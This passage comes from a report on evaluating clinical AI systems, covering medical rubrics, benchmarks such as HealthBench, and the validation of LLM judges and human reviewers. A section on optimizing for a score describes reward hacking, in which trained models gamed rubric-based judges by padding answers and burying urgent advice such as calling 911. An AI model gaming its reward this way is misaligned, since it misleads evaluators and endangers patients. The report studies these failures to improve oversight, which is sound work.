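Doctors who used Hyperscribe with patients had trouble with the same part of the note. Canvas collected 107 comments from them in late 2025. The most common theme, with 42 comments, was that Hyperscribe failed to produce proper chart entries, and one of the main complaints was that plans were too brief. Others described confusing pause and stop buttons, a problem that scoring notes with a rubric would not reveal. A practice therefore needs to collect users' complaints as well as scores.

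### Scoring independently and measuring agreement

At least two people should score the same notes without seeing each other's verdicts or knowing which system wrote the notes. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of verdicts that match, but it can mislead when most notes get the same verdict.

Suppose two doctors each judge whether a set of notes meets 100 criteria. Both mark 85 as met and five as not met. They disagree about the other ten, with each doctor marking five of them as not met. The doctors agree on 90% of the criteria. But the practice most wants to find failures, and they agree on only five of the 15 that at least one of them found.

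Zheng and colleagues use macro-F1, which gives the two verdicts equal weight. The score for each verdict is twice the number of criteria where both doctors gave it, divided by the total number of times the two doctors gave it. This is 170/180, or 0.94, for "met" and 10/20, or 0.50, for "not met." Macro-F1 is the average of these two scores, 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

When two groups of physicians judged the same 82,500 criteria, their agreement, measured by macro-F1, ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on which model had written the answers. They often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Scorers who keep disagreeing about a criterion should discuss it, rewrite it and try it on new notes, because if they only agree on a score for the old notes, the next scorer will have the same problem.

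Shah and colleagues instead measured whether two rubrics for the same case put ten notes in the same order. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of note pairs that the rubrics order the same way minus the share they order differently. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.42 means the rubrics agree on about 71% of pairs.

| Versions of Hyperscribe | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and a model's |
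|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

For the later versions, a model-written rubric that cost two cents agreed with a clinician's rubric at least about as well as another clinician's did. Shah and colleagues suggest that the notes had become so similar that they were harder to rank with clinicians' rubrics, and that the model-written rubrics had improved. The second reason is doubtful because the model wrote only one rubric per case, so its rubrics appear to have stayed the same while the notes changed.

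Model-written rubrics still offer a real saving and seem good enough for detecting a drop in quality between versions. But two rubrics can rank ten notes in the same order even when neither includes the emergency instruction, so a clinician should write the must-pass items.

### HealthBench and its successors

The best-known medical rubrics are those in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, most of them written by models. According to Zheng and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The criteria add points for good behavior and subtract them for bad, and none is a must-pass item. As in the chest-pain example, the score for each conversation is the points earned divided by the total of the positive points. The overall score is the average over all conversations.

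OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the scoring. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI validated it by comparing its verdicts with physicians', and that they matched about as often as physicians' verdicts matched each other's. The average scores concealed some unreliable behavior. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that worst-case performance was a third lower, and that models were unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

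HealthBench no longer distinguishes the best models well. The InclusionMed researchers ran it on eight models of varying ability and dropped it from their index because the scores were too close together, with a standard deviation of at most four points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes HealthBench as approaching a "noise ceiling" and recommends HealthBench Professional instead.

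HealthBench Professional uses conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT about patient care, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians reviewed the rubric for each case. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, list OpenAI's original results: 43.7 out of 100 for answers written by physicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional. It scored 58.3 on the original HealthBench and 36.6 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations.

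A rubric can describe a more complete answer than a busy doctor would write, so these figures do not show that GPT-6 Astra is a better doctor than the physicians. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians' own answers met only a third of the criteria. Longer answers also have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction took about 3.5 points (1,185/500 × 1.47) off their initial score of 68.2.

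How a team runs the test can affect the score as much as using a new model. In 115 of the 525 cases, the clinician asks a follow-up question. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for a company that sells medical AI, found that their system scored five to six points higher when it received the whole conversation instead of only the last message. Scores also shifted when they used a different AI judge. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, warns that OpenAI's and Anthropic's HealthBench scores are not comparable.

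The table compares the scoring rules. CHI-Bench, also part of *InclusionMed*, covers 75 administrative tasks in American healthcare, such as deciding whether an insurer should approve a treatment.

| Test | When an answer earns credit | Can points elsewhere make up for a dangerous error? | Highest reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | For each criterion it meets | Yes | 64.7 (GPT-6 Astra) |
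| ClinConsensus | Once it meets 10 of 30 criteria | Yes | 32.9 (GPT-5.2) |
| PhysicianBench | Only if it passes every checkpoint | No, if a checkpoint covers the error | 62.0 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| CHI-Bench | Only if it passes every check | No, if a check covers the error | 25.3 (Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1) |

The scores come from different tasks and different groups of models, so they don't show that one test is harder than another for the same reason.

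MedHELM is broader than any of these tests. It combines many medical datasets so that people can compare models on separate kinds of work rather than by a single total. *InclusionMed* shows why separate comparisons are useful. GPT-6 Luna ranked eighth of 22 models on tasks that need reasoning but 20th on tasks where it had to act. On HealthBench Professional, all ten leading models did worse at planning treatment than at assessment and diagnosis. A hospital that wants help with treatment plans should look at the treatment-planning result first, then test the model on its own cases.

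### Rubrics for biological research

Research committees often apply different standards when deciding whether a proposed experiment is worth doing. Ghose and Hyun propose a common rubric in *Toward computational assessment of scientific justification across biomedical research lifecycles*. The rubric divides research into seven stages, from the first idea to public communication, and scores each stage on seven components, including scientific rigor, feasibility and ethics, with 67 criteria in all. Each stage has 100 points, divided among the components according to the stage's purpose. At the ethical approval stage, ethics and patient safety are worth 33 points and feasibility is worth five. At the funding stage, feasibility is worth 40.

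Ghose and Hyun also built a prototype, SciJust.AI, in which language models score a proposal and explain each score. They present the weights as a starting point and have not validated them. Their example evaluations show that the software runs, but not that it helps committees choose better experiments.

The totals have the same weakness as the chest-pain rubric. A proposal could get no points for ethics and patient safety and still score 67 out of 100 at the ethical approval stage. Any committee using the rubric should require proposals to pass this component.

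Scoring is easier when someone already has the right answer. ALE-CLI, another test in *InclusionMed*, includes 22 computing tasks from medical research. An AI agent receives data files and software, and must produce working code or a report of its analysis. Graders compare its work with reference results and a list of requirements, and give partial credit. The highest-ranked model overall, Gemini 4 Argon, scored about 53 out of 100, based on the published averages. That figure is imprecise because there are only 22 tasks.

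### When an experiment supplies the answer

A new laboratory protocol has no reference answer, but scientists can test it in the lab. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) tested whether GPT-5 could improve molecular cloning, a standard procedure for getting bacteria to copy a piece of DNA. In each of the five rounds in the main part of the study, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten reactions, scientists carried them out, and GPT-5 received the best results before proposing more. From the same amount of DNA, the final protocol produced 79 times as many clones as the standard one, and the scientists confirmed the clones by sequencing them.

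A rubric might have rejected the most effective idea. Most of the improvement came from spinning the bacteria down and concentrating them before adding the DNA. Biologists generally avoid this because they consider the cells fragile, so an expert could easily have written a criterion that deducted points for it.

Scoring outputs by experiment takes time and materials, and a single result can mislead. When the scientists repeated the eight most promising reactions, many showed smaller effects than before. OpenAI was also testing its own model, and it used only one cloning setup. A count of clones can't show whether a protocol was safe to attempt. Someone has to judge that before the experiment, and a must-pass item is a reasonable way to make sure they do.

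### How few criteria test sources, limits or challenges

The InclusionMed researchers sorted 2,331 rubric items by what each one tests:

| What the item tests | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 1,211 | 52% |
| Completeness | 312 | 13% |
| Whether a clinician can act on the answer | 281 | 12% |
| Medical safety | 218 | 9% |
| Gathering and clarifying information | 201 | 9% |
| Communication and following instructions | 81 | 3% |
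| Adapting to the setting and its resources | 27 | 1% |

More than half the items test accuracy, and no category covers sources, stated limits or the ability to challenge an answer. Some items probably still test these things, since one that asks for a warning about uncertainty could be listed under accuracy or safety. But an output could do well on most of the items without being traceable, bounded or contestable.

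*ClinConsensus* lists 73 general criteria that physicians consulted when writing their rubrics. By a rough count, three concern sources, such as whether the answer names the guideline it relies on. Four concern limits, such as whether it avoids presenting a likely conclusion as certain. Another four concern finding and correcting errors, but none requires a reply to a person who objects. These 11 criteria make up 15% of the list, and physicians did not have to use any of them in a particular case.

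The practice could add such items to its chest-pain rubric. For traceability, each statement in the note should link to the right moment in the recording. For limits, the scribe should mark any passage it could not hear clearly, instead of guessing at an allergy, for example. Contestability is harder to score from the text because it depends on what the practice does after someone objects. The practice could test it by submitting a few objections to notes with known errors, then recording who replied, how long it took and whether anyone corrected the note.

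## Checking the AI judges that apply rubrics

Scoring notes with a rubric takes people a long time. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, human evaluators took an average of 600 seconds to score an AI-written summary of a patient's records, while OpenAI's o3-mini took 22. At those speeds, scoring 10,000 summaries would take people about 1,670 hours and the model about 61.

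Ordinary software can do some checks, such as confirming the arithmetic of a dose, without a person or an AI judge. A judge is useful when a check requires interpreting text, for example to decide whether a note captured the side effects that made a patient stop a medicine. But judges make mistakes, so anyone who relies on their scores has to check them.

### From measuring a system to changing it

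Abou Mrad and colleagues describe three roles for a judge's scores, which can overlap:

- Observe or inform: A practice tracks its scribe's average score, or a clinician sees a score beside a note they were already going to review.
- Shape or select: The score decides which notes a clinician reads, blocks a note, or picks the prompt that goes live.
- Supply labels or rewards: The scores change the scribe's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

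A team can go from observing to selecting without meaning to. If it tries five prompts and keeps the one with the highest average score, it has used the judge to select a prompt. Sending only low-scoring notes to a clinician is also selection, because nobody reads the rest.

If a team only wants to observe the scribe, it needs to know how closely the judge's scores match clinicians' scores on similar notes. Once the team uses those scores to change the scribe, it also needs evidence that the new notes are better, and that evidence can't come from the judge.

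### How to validate a judge

The recommendations of Abou Mrad and colleagues amount to five steps:

1. Lock the judge. Record the model version, the full prompt, the rubric, the settings and the rule for combining scores. If any of these changes, it is a new judge.
2. Have several clinicians score the same cases with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's scores or each other's.
3. Report the results for each criterion separately.
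4. Set the thresholds that the judge must meet before anyone sees the results.
5. Have clinicians read a random sample of the notes that the judge did not flag.

Several clinicians are needed because one may not be a reliable reference. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts. The urologists reached only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's opinion counted as correct.

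How to handle disagreement between clinicians depends on the criterion. A note either contains the emergency instruction or it doesn't, so if two clinicians disagree, one of them has made a mistake and they should settle it. Whether a note is complete enough is partly a matter of opinion, so the team should keep all the ratings and report whether the AI judge's rating falls within the clinicians' range.

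Separate results for each criterion matter because a judge can be good at one and mediocre at another. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a judge with a senior ophthalmologist on 640 ratings of answers to questions about eyes. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.79 for accuracy but only 0.44 for completeness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

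The random sample in step 5 is for finding failures that the judge misses and so can't refer to anyone. It has to be fairly large, because even if clinicians read 100 unflagged notes and find nothing wrong, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

Many published studies skip some of these checks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Abou Mrad et al., 2026) covers 49 studies, of which 36 reported no test for bias. Thirteen of the 49 involved no human experts in validation, and those that did used a median of three.

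### How high agreement can hide missed failures

Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example in which clinicians and an AI judge each label 100 notes as safe or unsafe, depending on whether the note preserved an emergency instruction. The judge misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms. The table shows the effect of these errors when unsafe notes are common and when they are rare.

| | 50 unsafe notes | 5 unsafe notes |
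|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, and the judge flags it | 45 | 0 |
| Unsafe, but the judge passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Safe, but the judge flags it | 5 | 5 |
| Safe, and the judge passes it | 45 | 90 |
| **Agreement** | **90%** | **90%** |
| **Sensitivity** | **90%** | **0%** |
| **Kappa** | **0.80** | **−0.05** |

Agreement is the same in both columns, but the judge in the second column has not caught a single unsafe note. Kappa reveals this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

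kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the first column, the clinicians and the judge each call half the notes unsafe. They would agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of notes, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. In the second column, each calls 5% unsafe. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/0.095, or about −0.05, which means they agreed slightly less often than they would by chance.

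Not every chance-corrected measure shows this problem. Gwet's AC1, another common one, would be 0.89 in the second column. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) found a real case in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. They tested six models that hospitals can download and run themselves. In one task, finding errors in German letters to cancer patients, the models detected between 13% and 90% of the harmful errors. The judge that detected 90% had the lowest AC1, 0.52, because it also raised many false alarms, so a hospital that chose its judge by AC1 would have rejected the one that found the most harmful errors.

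A team should therefore publish the four counts as well as any summary. It also needs enough unsafe notes, because with only five, each one changes sensitivity by 20 percentage points. If the team adds known unsafe notes to reach that number, it can't use the sample to estimate what share of flags will be right in ordinary work. Suppose the judge in the first column keeps its 90% sensitivity and still flags 10% of safe notes. Among 1,000 ordinary notes, 50 of them unsafe, it would catch 45 and raise 95 false alarms. About 32% of its flags would be right, compared with 90% in the test.

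### Missing facts

To test whether judges notice omissions, Fox and colleagues needed notes with known omissions. They listed the facts in each transcript, produced a clean note containing them, and then made flawed copies, removing a fact from 293 and adding or altering one in 202. They tried eight judge designs, which differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it was run once or eight times.

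A working judge should score the flawed copy lower than the clean one. With ties counted as half, the eight designs did this for 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered facts, but for only 50% to 63% of the pairs with missing facts, where chance would give 50%. The task is harder in practice because there is no clean copy to compare with. Two of the designs flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes.

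Fox and colleagues think this happens because an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. Rewording the prompt, running the judge more often and using software to optimize the prompt all failed to produce a usable detector. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking whether each one appears in the note partly worked. A version that does this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A version that uses a single long prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The single-prompt version cost about a tenth as much, but the multi-step version, though slower, names the missing fact, which makes its flags easier to act on. Neither version worked when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

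The researchers ran the eight designs without extended reasoning to keep costs realistic. When they reran two of them on a Gemini model that always reasons, one caught about 20% of omissions with at most 3.6% false alarms. Better models and settings may therefore help, though that judge still missed most omissions.

AI judges have similar trouble with chatbot answers to patients. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could tell complete answers from incomplete ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.66, and no higher than 0.56 on answers that clinicians had labeled directly. Clinicians using these judges to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

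Even when an AI judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case that would count as a success if only the verdicts were compared, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen. The judge objected that the answer did not mention conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

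Adding a specific criterion to the rubric may not be enough. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit," where a judge gives a high score for a criterion even though the answer lacks the information the criterion requires. A practice could guard against this by making the judge quote the sentence that contains the emergency instruction and using ordinary software to confirm that the sentence is in the note. A clinician would still have to check some of the quotations, because the judge could quote a sentence that is in the note but doesn't contain the instruction.

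### Changing only the instruction

In their audit of three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues had a model propose possible errors and AI reviewers confirm or reject them. They instructed the reviewers to reject an error if there was any defensible reason to. To measure the effect of this instruction, the researchers had 1,295 of the proposed errors reviewed again under a more lenient instruction, keeping the model, the evidence and all the settings the same. The share of errors confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

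The choice of model also affected the results. Used alone with the same strict instruction, one company's model found a failure in 27.8% of the sampled notes, and another company's model did so in 54.8%.

Neither instruction is clearly better. A physician on the research team read 21 errors that the strict reviewers had confirmed and upheld 20. The same physician read nine that the reviewers had rejected despite rating them important, and judged all nine genuine. The strict instruction therefore led reviewers to confirm few false errors but reject some real ones. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates needs to know whether both used the same judge with the same instruction, because otherwise the difference may come entirely from the judging rather than the scribes.

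More detailed instructions don't necessarily improve an AI judge. When Pakull and colleagues added explicit rules for each criterion, every model's scores moved further from the experts' on the tasks that used rating scales. Adding worked examples helped most of the models on those tasks. But no prompt style improved any model on all three kinds of task they tested, so a team has to test each change.

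### Unsafe answers that pass

A judge that performs well in one format can fail in another. In Abou Mrad and colleagues' evaluation of a system that supports decisions about children's care, the judges agreed with physicians when they rated safety on a graded scale. But when prompted for a pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Their sensitivity of at most 11% would make them useless for blocking unsafe answers.

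Pakull and colleagues measured what would happen if a German hospital replaced its expert reviewers with an AI judge. For each format, they used a judge that had matched the experts relatively well.

| Task | What changes when the judge replaces the experts | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a text on a scale | 57.2% of ratings | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Choose the better of two discharge summaries | 41.7% of winners | 26.9% to 58.4% |
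| Find major or critical errors | The judge misses 10% of them | 5% to 18% |

Many of these changes went in the same direction. The experts preferred the summary written by a person in 84.6% of comparisons and the AI-written one in 7.4%. The judge preferred the person's summary in 66.3% and the AI's in 33.7%. A hospital that used this judge to compare AI summaries with its doctors' would overrate the AI summaries. All six models also changed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases when the researchers reversed the order of the two summaries.

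On the rating scales, the judges' ratings differed most from the experts' where the experts were unanimous, which is where a wrong score is hardest to defend as a difference of opinion. The results come from one hospital and from models small enough to run on its own computers, so the leading commercial models might do better.

### Panels of judges

Using several judges can catch more errors, but it helps less the more their mistakes overlap, as with a second opinion from another AI system. Suppose three judges each miss 30% of unsafe notes, and a clinician reads every note that any of them flags. The panel will miss 2.7% of them (0.3³) if the judges' errors are independent, but 30% if they all miss the same notes.

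In practice, AI judges seem to share many errors. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters on text in eight languages, using tests developed by Indian communities. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% as high as the agreement among people. Combining judges moved the scores toward the judges' shared view rather than the human one. Most of the gap disappeared on the one criterion that had a verifiable answer. The texts were not clinical notes, but Abou Mrad and colleagues report a similar result from the evaluation of children's care, where the judges agreed with each other more than with physicians, and panels matched physicians no better than the best single judge did.

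Pakull and colleagues also found no measurable gain from a panel, although they suspect that a few outlying scores distorted the panel's results. Other studies have found that panels help. A team that wants to use one should use cases labeled by clinicians to measure how often its judges miss the same failures, since agreement among the judges doesn't show this.

### How optimizing for a score rewards what the judge misses

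These errors do more damage when a team uses the scores to improve a system. In a hypothetical example, a judge catches 90% of invented facts but only 10% of missing emergency instructions, and it never raises a false alarm. A team uses this judge to compare two prompts on 1,000 notes each, and no note has both errors.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an invented fact | 40 | 10 |
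| Notes missing an emergency instruction | 20 | 80 |
| Notes that the judge flags | 38 | 17 |
| Notes with either error | 60 | 90 |

Prompt B produces more faulty notes and omits four times as many emergency instructions, but the team picks it because the judge flags fewer than half as many of its notes.

Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of a new prompt meant to make AI systems safer. According to one AI judge, the prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, but a judge from another model family put the reduction at 13.1 points. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

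Training on a judge's scores repeats this selection many thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge consistently gives credit for something it shouldn't, the model learns to do more of it, which researchers call reward hacking.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on about 12,500 medical prompts and compared the training judge's scores with those of three stronger judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the scores became less trustworthy as training went on. When the model started to earn credit for a criterion, all three stronger judges rejected that credit 39% of the time at first and 65% by the end, often because the answer met only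 part of the criterion. A better training judge kept the figure between 15% and 21%.

The better judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were also flawed. The three strong judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used a rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without one. Without a rubric, they rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric points were for including something, and few were for avoiding errors. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones.

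*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how adding up rubric points can delay urgent advice. The researchers trained small models on medical consultations, using the rubric total as the reward. In one answer, the instruction to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters of other text. Given the message "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral.

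The researchers gave each model two scores out of 100. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training.

| Smaller of the two models | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After training on summed points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| After training on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

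Judged by coverage alone, training on summed points appeared to improve the model. To find out which changes to an answer affected the reward, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and scored them again. Mentioning a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and a harmless rewording changed it by about as much.

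The answers had become four times as long, but length alone doesn't explain the result, since cutting them by 42% left appropriateness about the same. The researchers then grouped related criteria (last row of the table). An answer earned points for a group only if it met every criterion in it and avoided a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. This works much like a must-pass item. The grouping recovered some of the lost appropriateness, but the model still scored well below where it started.

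Both studies used AI judges for the final comparison, and neither measured harm to patients. The damage isn't inevitable. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained models on creative and other writing, judges without a rubric strongly preferred the trained versions. Still, the medical results are a good reason not to accept a rising score as proof of improvement.

### A sealed and blinded comparison

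Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the changed system directly with the version it would replace, on a sealed set of cases not used in development. The assessors should not have helped build the judge or choose the new version, and they should not know which system wrote which output or how the judge scored it. The team should decide in advance what result would be good enough, and examine harms and results for particular patient groups separately from the average.

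To compare the old and new versions of an AI scribe, the practice could set aside 300 recorded visits and have both versions write a note for each. Clinicians would read the two notes in random order, with the recording available. The practice might decide beforehand to adopt the new version only if it omits no more emergency instructions than the old one.

The choice of visits affects how much the test can show. If all 300 contain an emergency instruction and the new version keeps every one, its true rate of losing them is probably below 1%. If the 300 are ordinary visits, perhaps 15 will contain such an instruction, and the new version could keep all 15 even if its true rate of losing them were nearly 20%.

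If the new version fails on the sealed set, and the team studies the failures, fixes them and runs the same test again, the set is no longer sealed because its cases have become part of development. Replacing some of the cases each time doesn't fully prevent this. The team needs new cases for each release decision, or a protocol that limits what it learns from each test.

As with checks on single outputs, testing should match the risk. A blinded comparison followed by a closely watched launch may be enough for a small change to a note's format. For a broad change with serious risks, Abou Mrad and colleagues want a study in the clinic before full release. If a developer claims that a judge's labels can replace clinicians' labels in training, they propose training two otherwise identical models, one on each kind of label, and comparing them. A hospital that buys a finished model can't do this,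 but it can ask the vendor where the labels came from.

Nobody has yet tested how practical these proposals are. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, FDA guidance on planned updates to AI devices calls for separate test data but sets no thresholds for AI judges.

### After release

Both the scribe and the judge can change after launch, and a steady score can hide this. Suppose clinicians who audit random notes begin to find more missing instructions, but the judge's average score stays the same. The scribe may have become worse in a way the judge doesn't detect, or the judge may have become more lenient. Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of notes clinicians have already labeled can show whether its behavior has changed. The practice also needs clinicians to label recent notes, because the fixed set can't show whether the judge still works on notes from current patients.

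If the judge blocks notes or decides which ones a clinician reads, the audits should include notes it rejected as well as notes it passed. Before a practice switches off a faulty judge, it should make sure something else will catch the unsafe notes the judge was blocking.

### The case for using judges

Judges often agree with clinicians. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compared a judge with physicians on answers to real patients' questions about surgery, and they agreed on 93.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.85. In the study that timed o3-mini, the model was comparably reliable to expert evaluators. The judge of answers about eyes agreed with the senior ophthalmologist on accuracy more closely than a junior doctor did (a kappa of 0.79 against 0.66). *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement in many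 settings, although agreement varied widely with the task, the rubric and the model.

These good results don't contradict the failures. Many of them concern what a text contains, or combine all the criteria into one figure, while many of the bad results concern what is missing from a text or how often a judge catches rare, serious errors.

Abou Mrad and colleagues cite several clinical models that improved on benchmarks after training on AI judges' scores. Two of the reports on these models also include supporting ratings from blinded clinicians. None of the reports includes a prospective study comparing judges' labels with clinicians' labels on clinical measures independent of the training judge, so they suggest that the method can work, but not that a judge's labels are as good as a clinician's.

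Despite their results, Pakull and colleagues see two uses for current judges. A judge with a known bias may still rank versions of the same system consistently. It can also pick out notes for clinicians to read, as long as everyone understands that it will miss some errors.

Even a weak judge can be useful, because without one most notes usually go unchecked. Suppose 500 of a practice's 10,000 notes are missing something important. The single-prompt method that caught 36.9% of omissions with 6.2% false alarms would flag about 770 notes, of which about 185 would have a real omission. It would miss the other 315 or so faulty notes, but clinicians who read 770 notes at random would find only about 39. The practice would first have to adjust the judge to its own notes, because Fox and colleagues found that their thresholds did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes.

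## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on a person making the final check. A doctor reads the flagged notes, a dermatologist confirms the result for the mole, and a researcher accepts the analysis. Showing the source beside each claim is meant to help these people catch what the software missed, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

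Researchers have run several trials on whether human reviewers catch AI errors. Clinicians trust AI outputs more when they can see the sources, and their average accuracy can also rise. The results are much less encouraging when the AI is wrong.

### Appropriate reliance as two rates

People who use AI advice well accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance and measure it with two rates, which should both be close to 100%:

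- **Accepting correct advice:** Among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share where the person switched to the right answer.
- **Rejecting wrong advice:** Among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share where the person kept their own answer.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's doctors answer 1,000 questions on their own and get 700 right. The AI is right on 200 of the 300 questions they got wrong, and wrong on 100 of the 700 they got right. On the other 700 questions, the doctors and the AI are both right (600) or both wrong (100), and the advice changes nothing. The hospital tries two versions of the AI that give identical answers, but only one shows sources.

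| | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors accept correct advice | 100 of 200 (50%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Doctors reject wrong advice | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Doctors follow the AI in either case | 120 of 300 (40%) | 220 of 300 (73%) |
| Final answers that are right | 780 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |

When the AI's answers include sources, trust and accuracy both rise, but the number of right answers that doctors abandon for wrong ones also rises, from 20 to 60. A hospital that measured only accuracy would choose the version with sources and miss this increase.

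The gain in accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the hospital starts using the AI for patients it handles less well, so that it is right on only 100 of the questions the doctors got wrong and wrong on 200 of those they got right. If the doctors' two rates stay the same, they finish with 710 right answers without sources but only 660 with them, fewer than the 700 they got right without the AI.

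### Trials that measured trust

Adams and colleagues (May 2026) ran a randomized trial of atomic fact-checking, which compares each small claim with a guideline, on oncology treatment recommendations. The 356 clinicians gave 21 ratings each, for a total of 7,476. Trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. The average ratings differed by almost one standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.94), and researchers usually call an effect above 0.8 large.

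These figures combine trust in right and wrong recommendations, so they can't show whether clinicians got better at spotting the wrong ones. More trust in right recommendations is a benefit, but if trust in wrong ones rose by a similar amount, the display made errors harder to catch. This could easily happen, because fact-checking software accepts some wrong claims and misses omissions.

Carl, Hetz and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing clinicians’ trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*, tested a chatbot called UroBot, which shows a reference and a preview of the source text for each response. According to *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*, UroBot was GPT-4o with a retrieval system added. Thirty urologists compared it with ChatGPT on ten cancer cases:

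| | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 73% | 50% |
| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Verifiable sources | 84% | 35% |

The urologists consistently preferred UroBot and trusted it more. Some of that extra trust was probably deserved, because 28% of ChatGPT's citations were outdated or did not exist, while UroBot's pointed to the right page of the guideline. But the urologists themselves assessed whether the recommendations were correct, so a convincing wrong answer could have counted as a right one. UroBot also differed from ChatGPT in its answers and its display, and the trial can't separate their effects. Carl and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases may not cover the whole specialty.

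Doctors also trust an AI system more when they can watch it use tools. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians judged outputs on 315 exam-style cases. One model, OpenAI's o3, could search guidelines and run calculators, and the physicians could see each step. In 84% of cases, they preferred its reasoning with tools to its reasoning without them.

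In one case, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a racing heartbeat. The model recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment, when it had no tools. When it had tools, it looked up whether adenosine is safe in asthma, found a guideline against using it, and switched to verapamil. A doctor could follow and check each step.

Yan and colleagues still found cases where physicians ranked a wrong output highest, and counted these as over-reliance. That measure is rough because the physicians had to rank three outputs, so one had to come first even if all three were wrong.

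### When a cited answer is wrong

The most informative study of the two rates is by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and lists the passages it used from guidelines and a textbook. The 46 physicians, who came from 21 countries, each went through 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

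1. The physician answered alone.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and its sources, and rated whether each source supported the answer.
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

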